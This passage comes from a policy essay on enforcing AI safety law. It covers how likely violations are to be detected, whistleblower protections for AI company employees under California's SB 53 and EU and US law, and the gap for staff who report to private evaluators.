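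Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising fines. If that chance rose from 30 to 60 percent, the expected EU fine would double to €0.9 billion with no change in the law's maximum. Employees are the most likely to notice a violation, so detection depends heavily on whether they can safely report one. OpenAI's record on this is discouraging. Until 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

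SB 53 protects only staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel. An engineer on another team who saw a forged record might have no protection under SB 53. Since August 2026, European rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. US federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public.

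None of these laws clearly protects an employee who speaks to a private evaluator. SB 53 lists the people to whom staff may report, and organisations such as METR and Apollo Research are not among them. An OpenAI employee who noticed that a required safety test had not taken place could report it to California's attorney general with some legal protection. If the employee instead told an evaluator working on site, protection would depend mostly on OpenAI's rules about what staff may share. Three OpenAI employees have already lost their jobs in a dispute over those rules.
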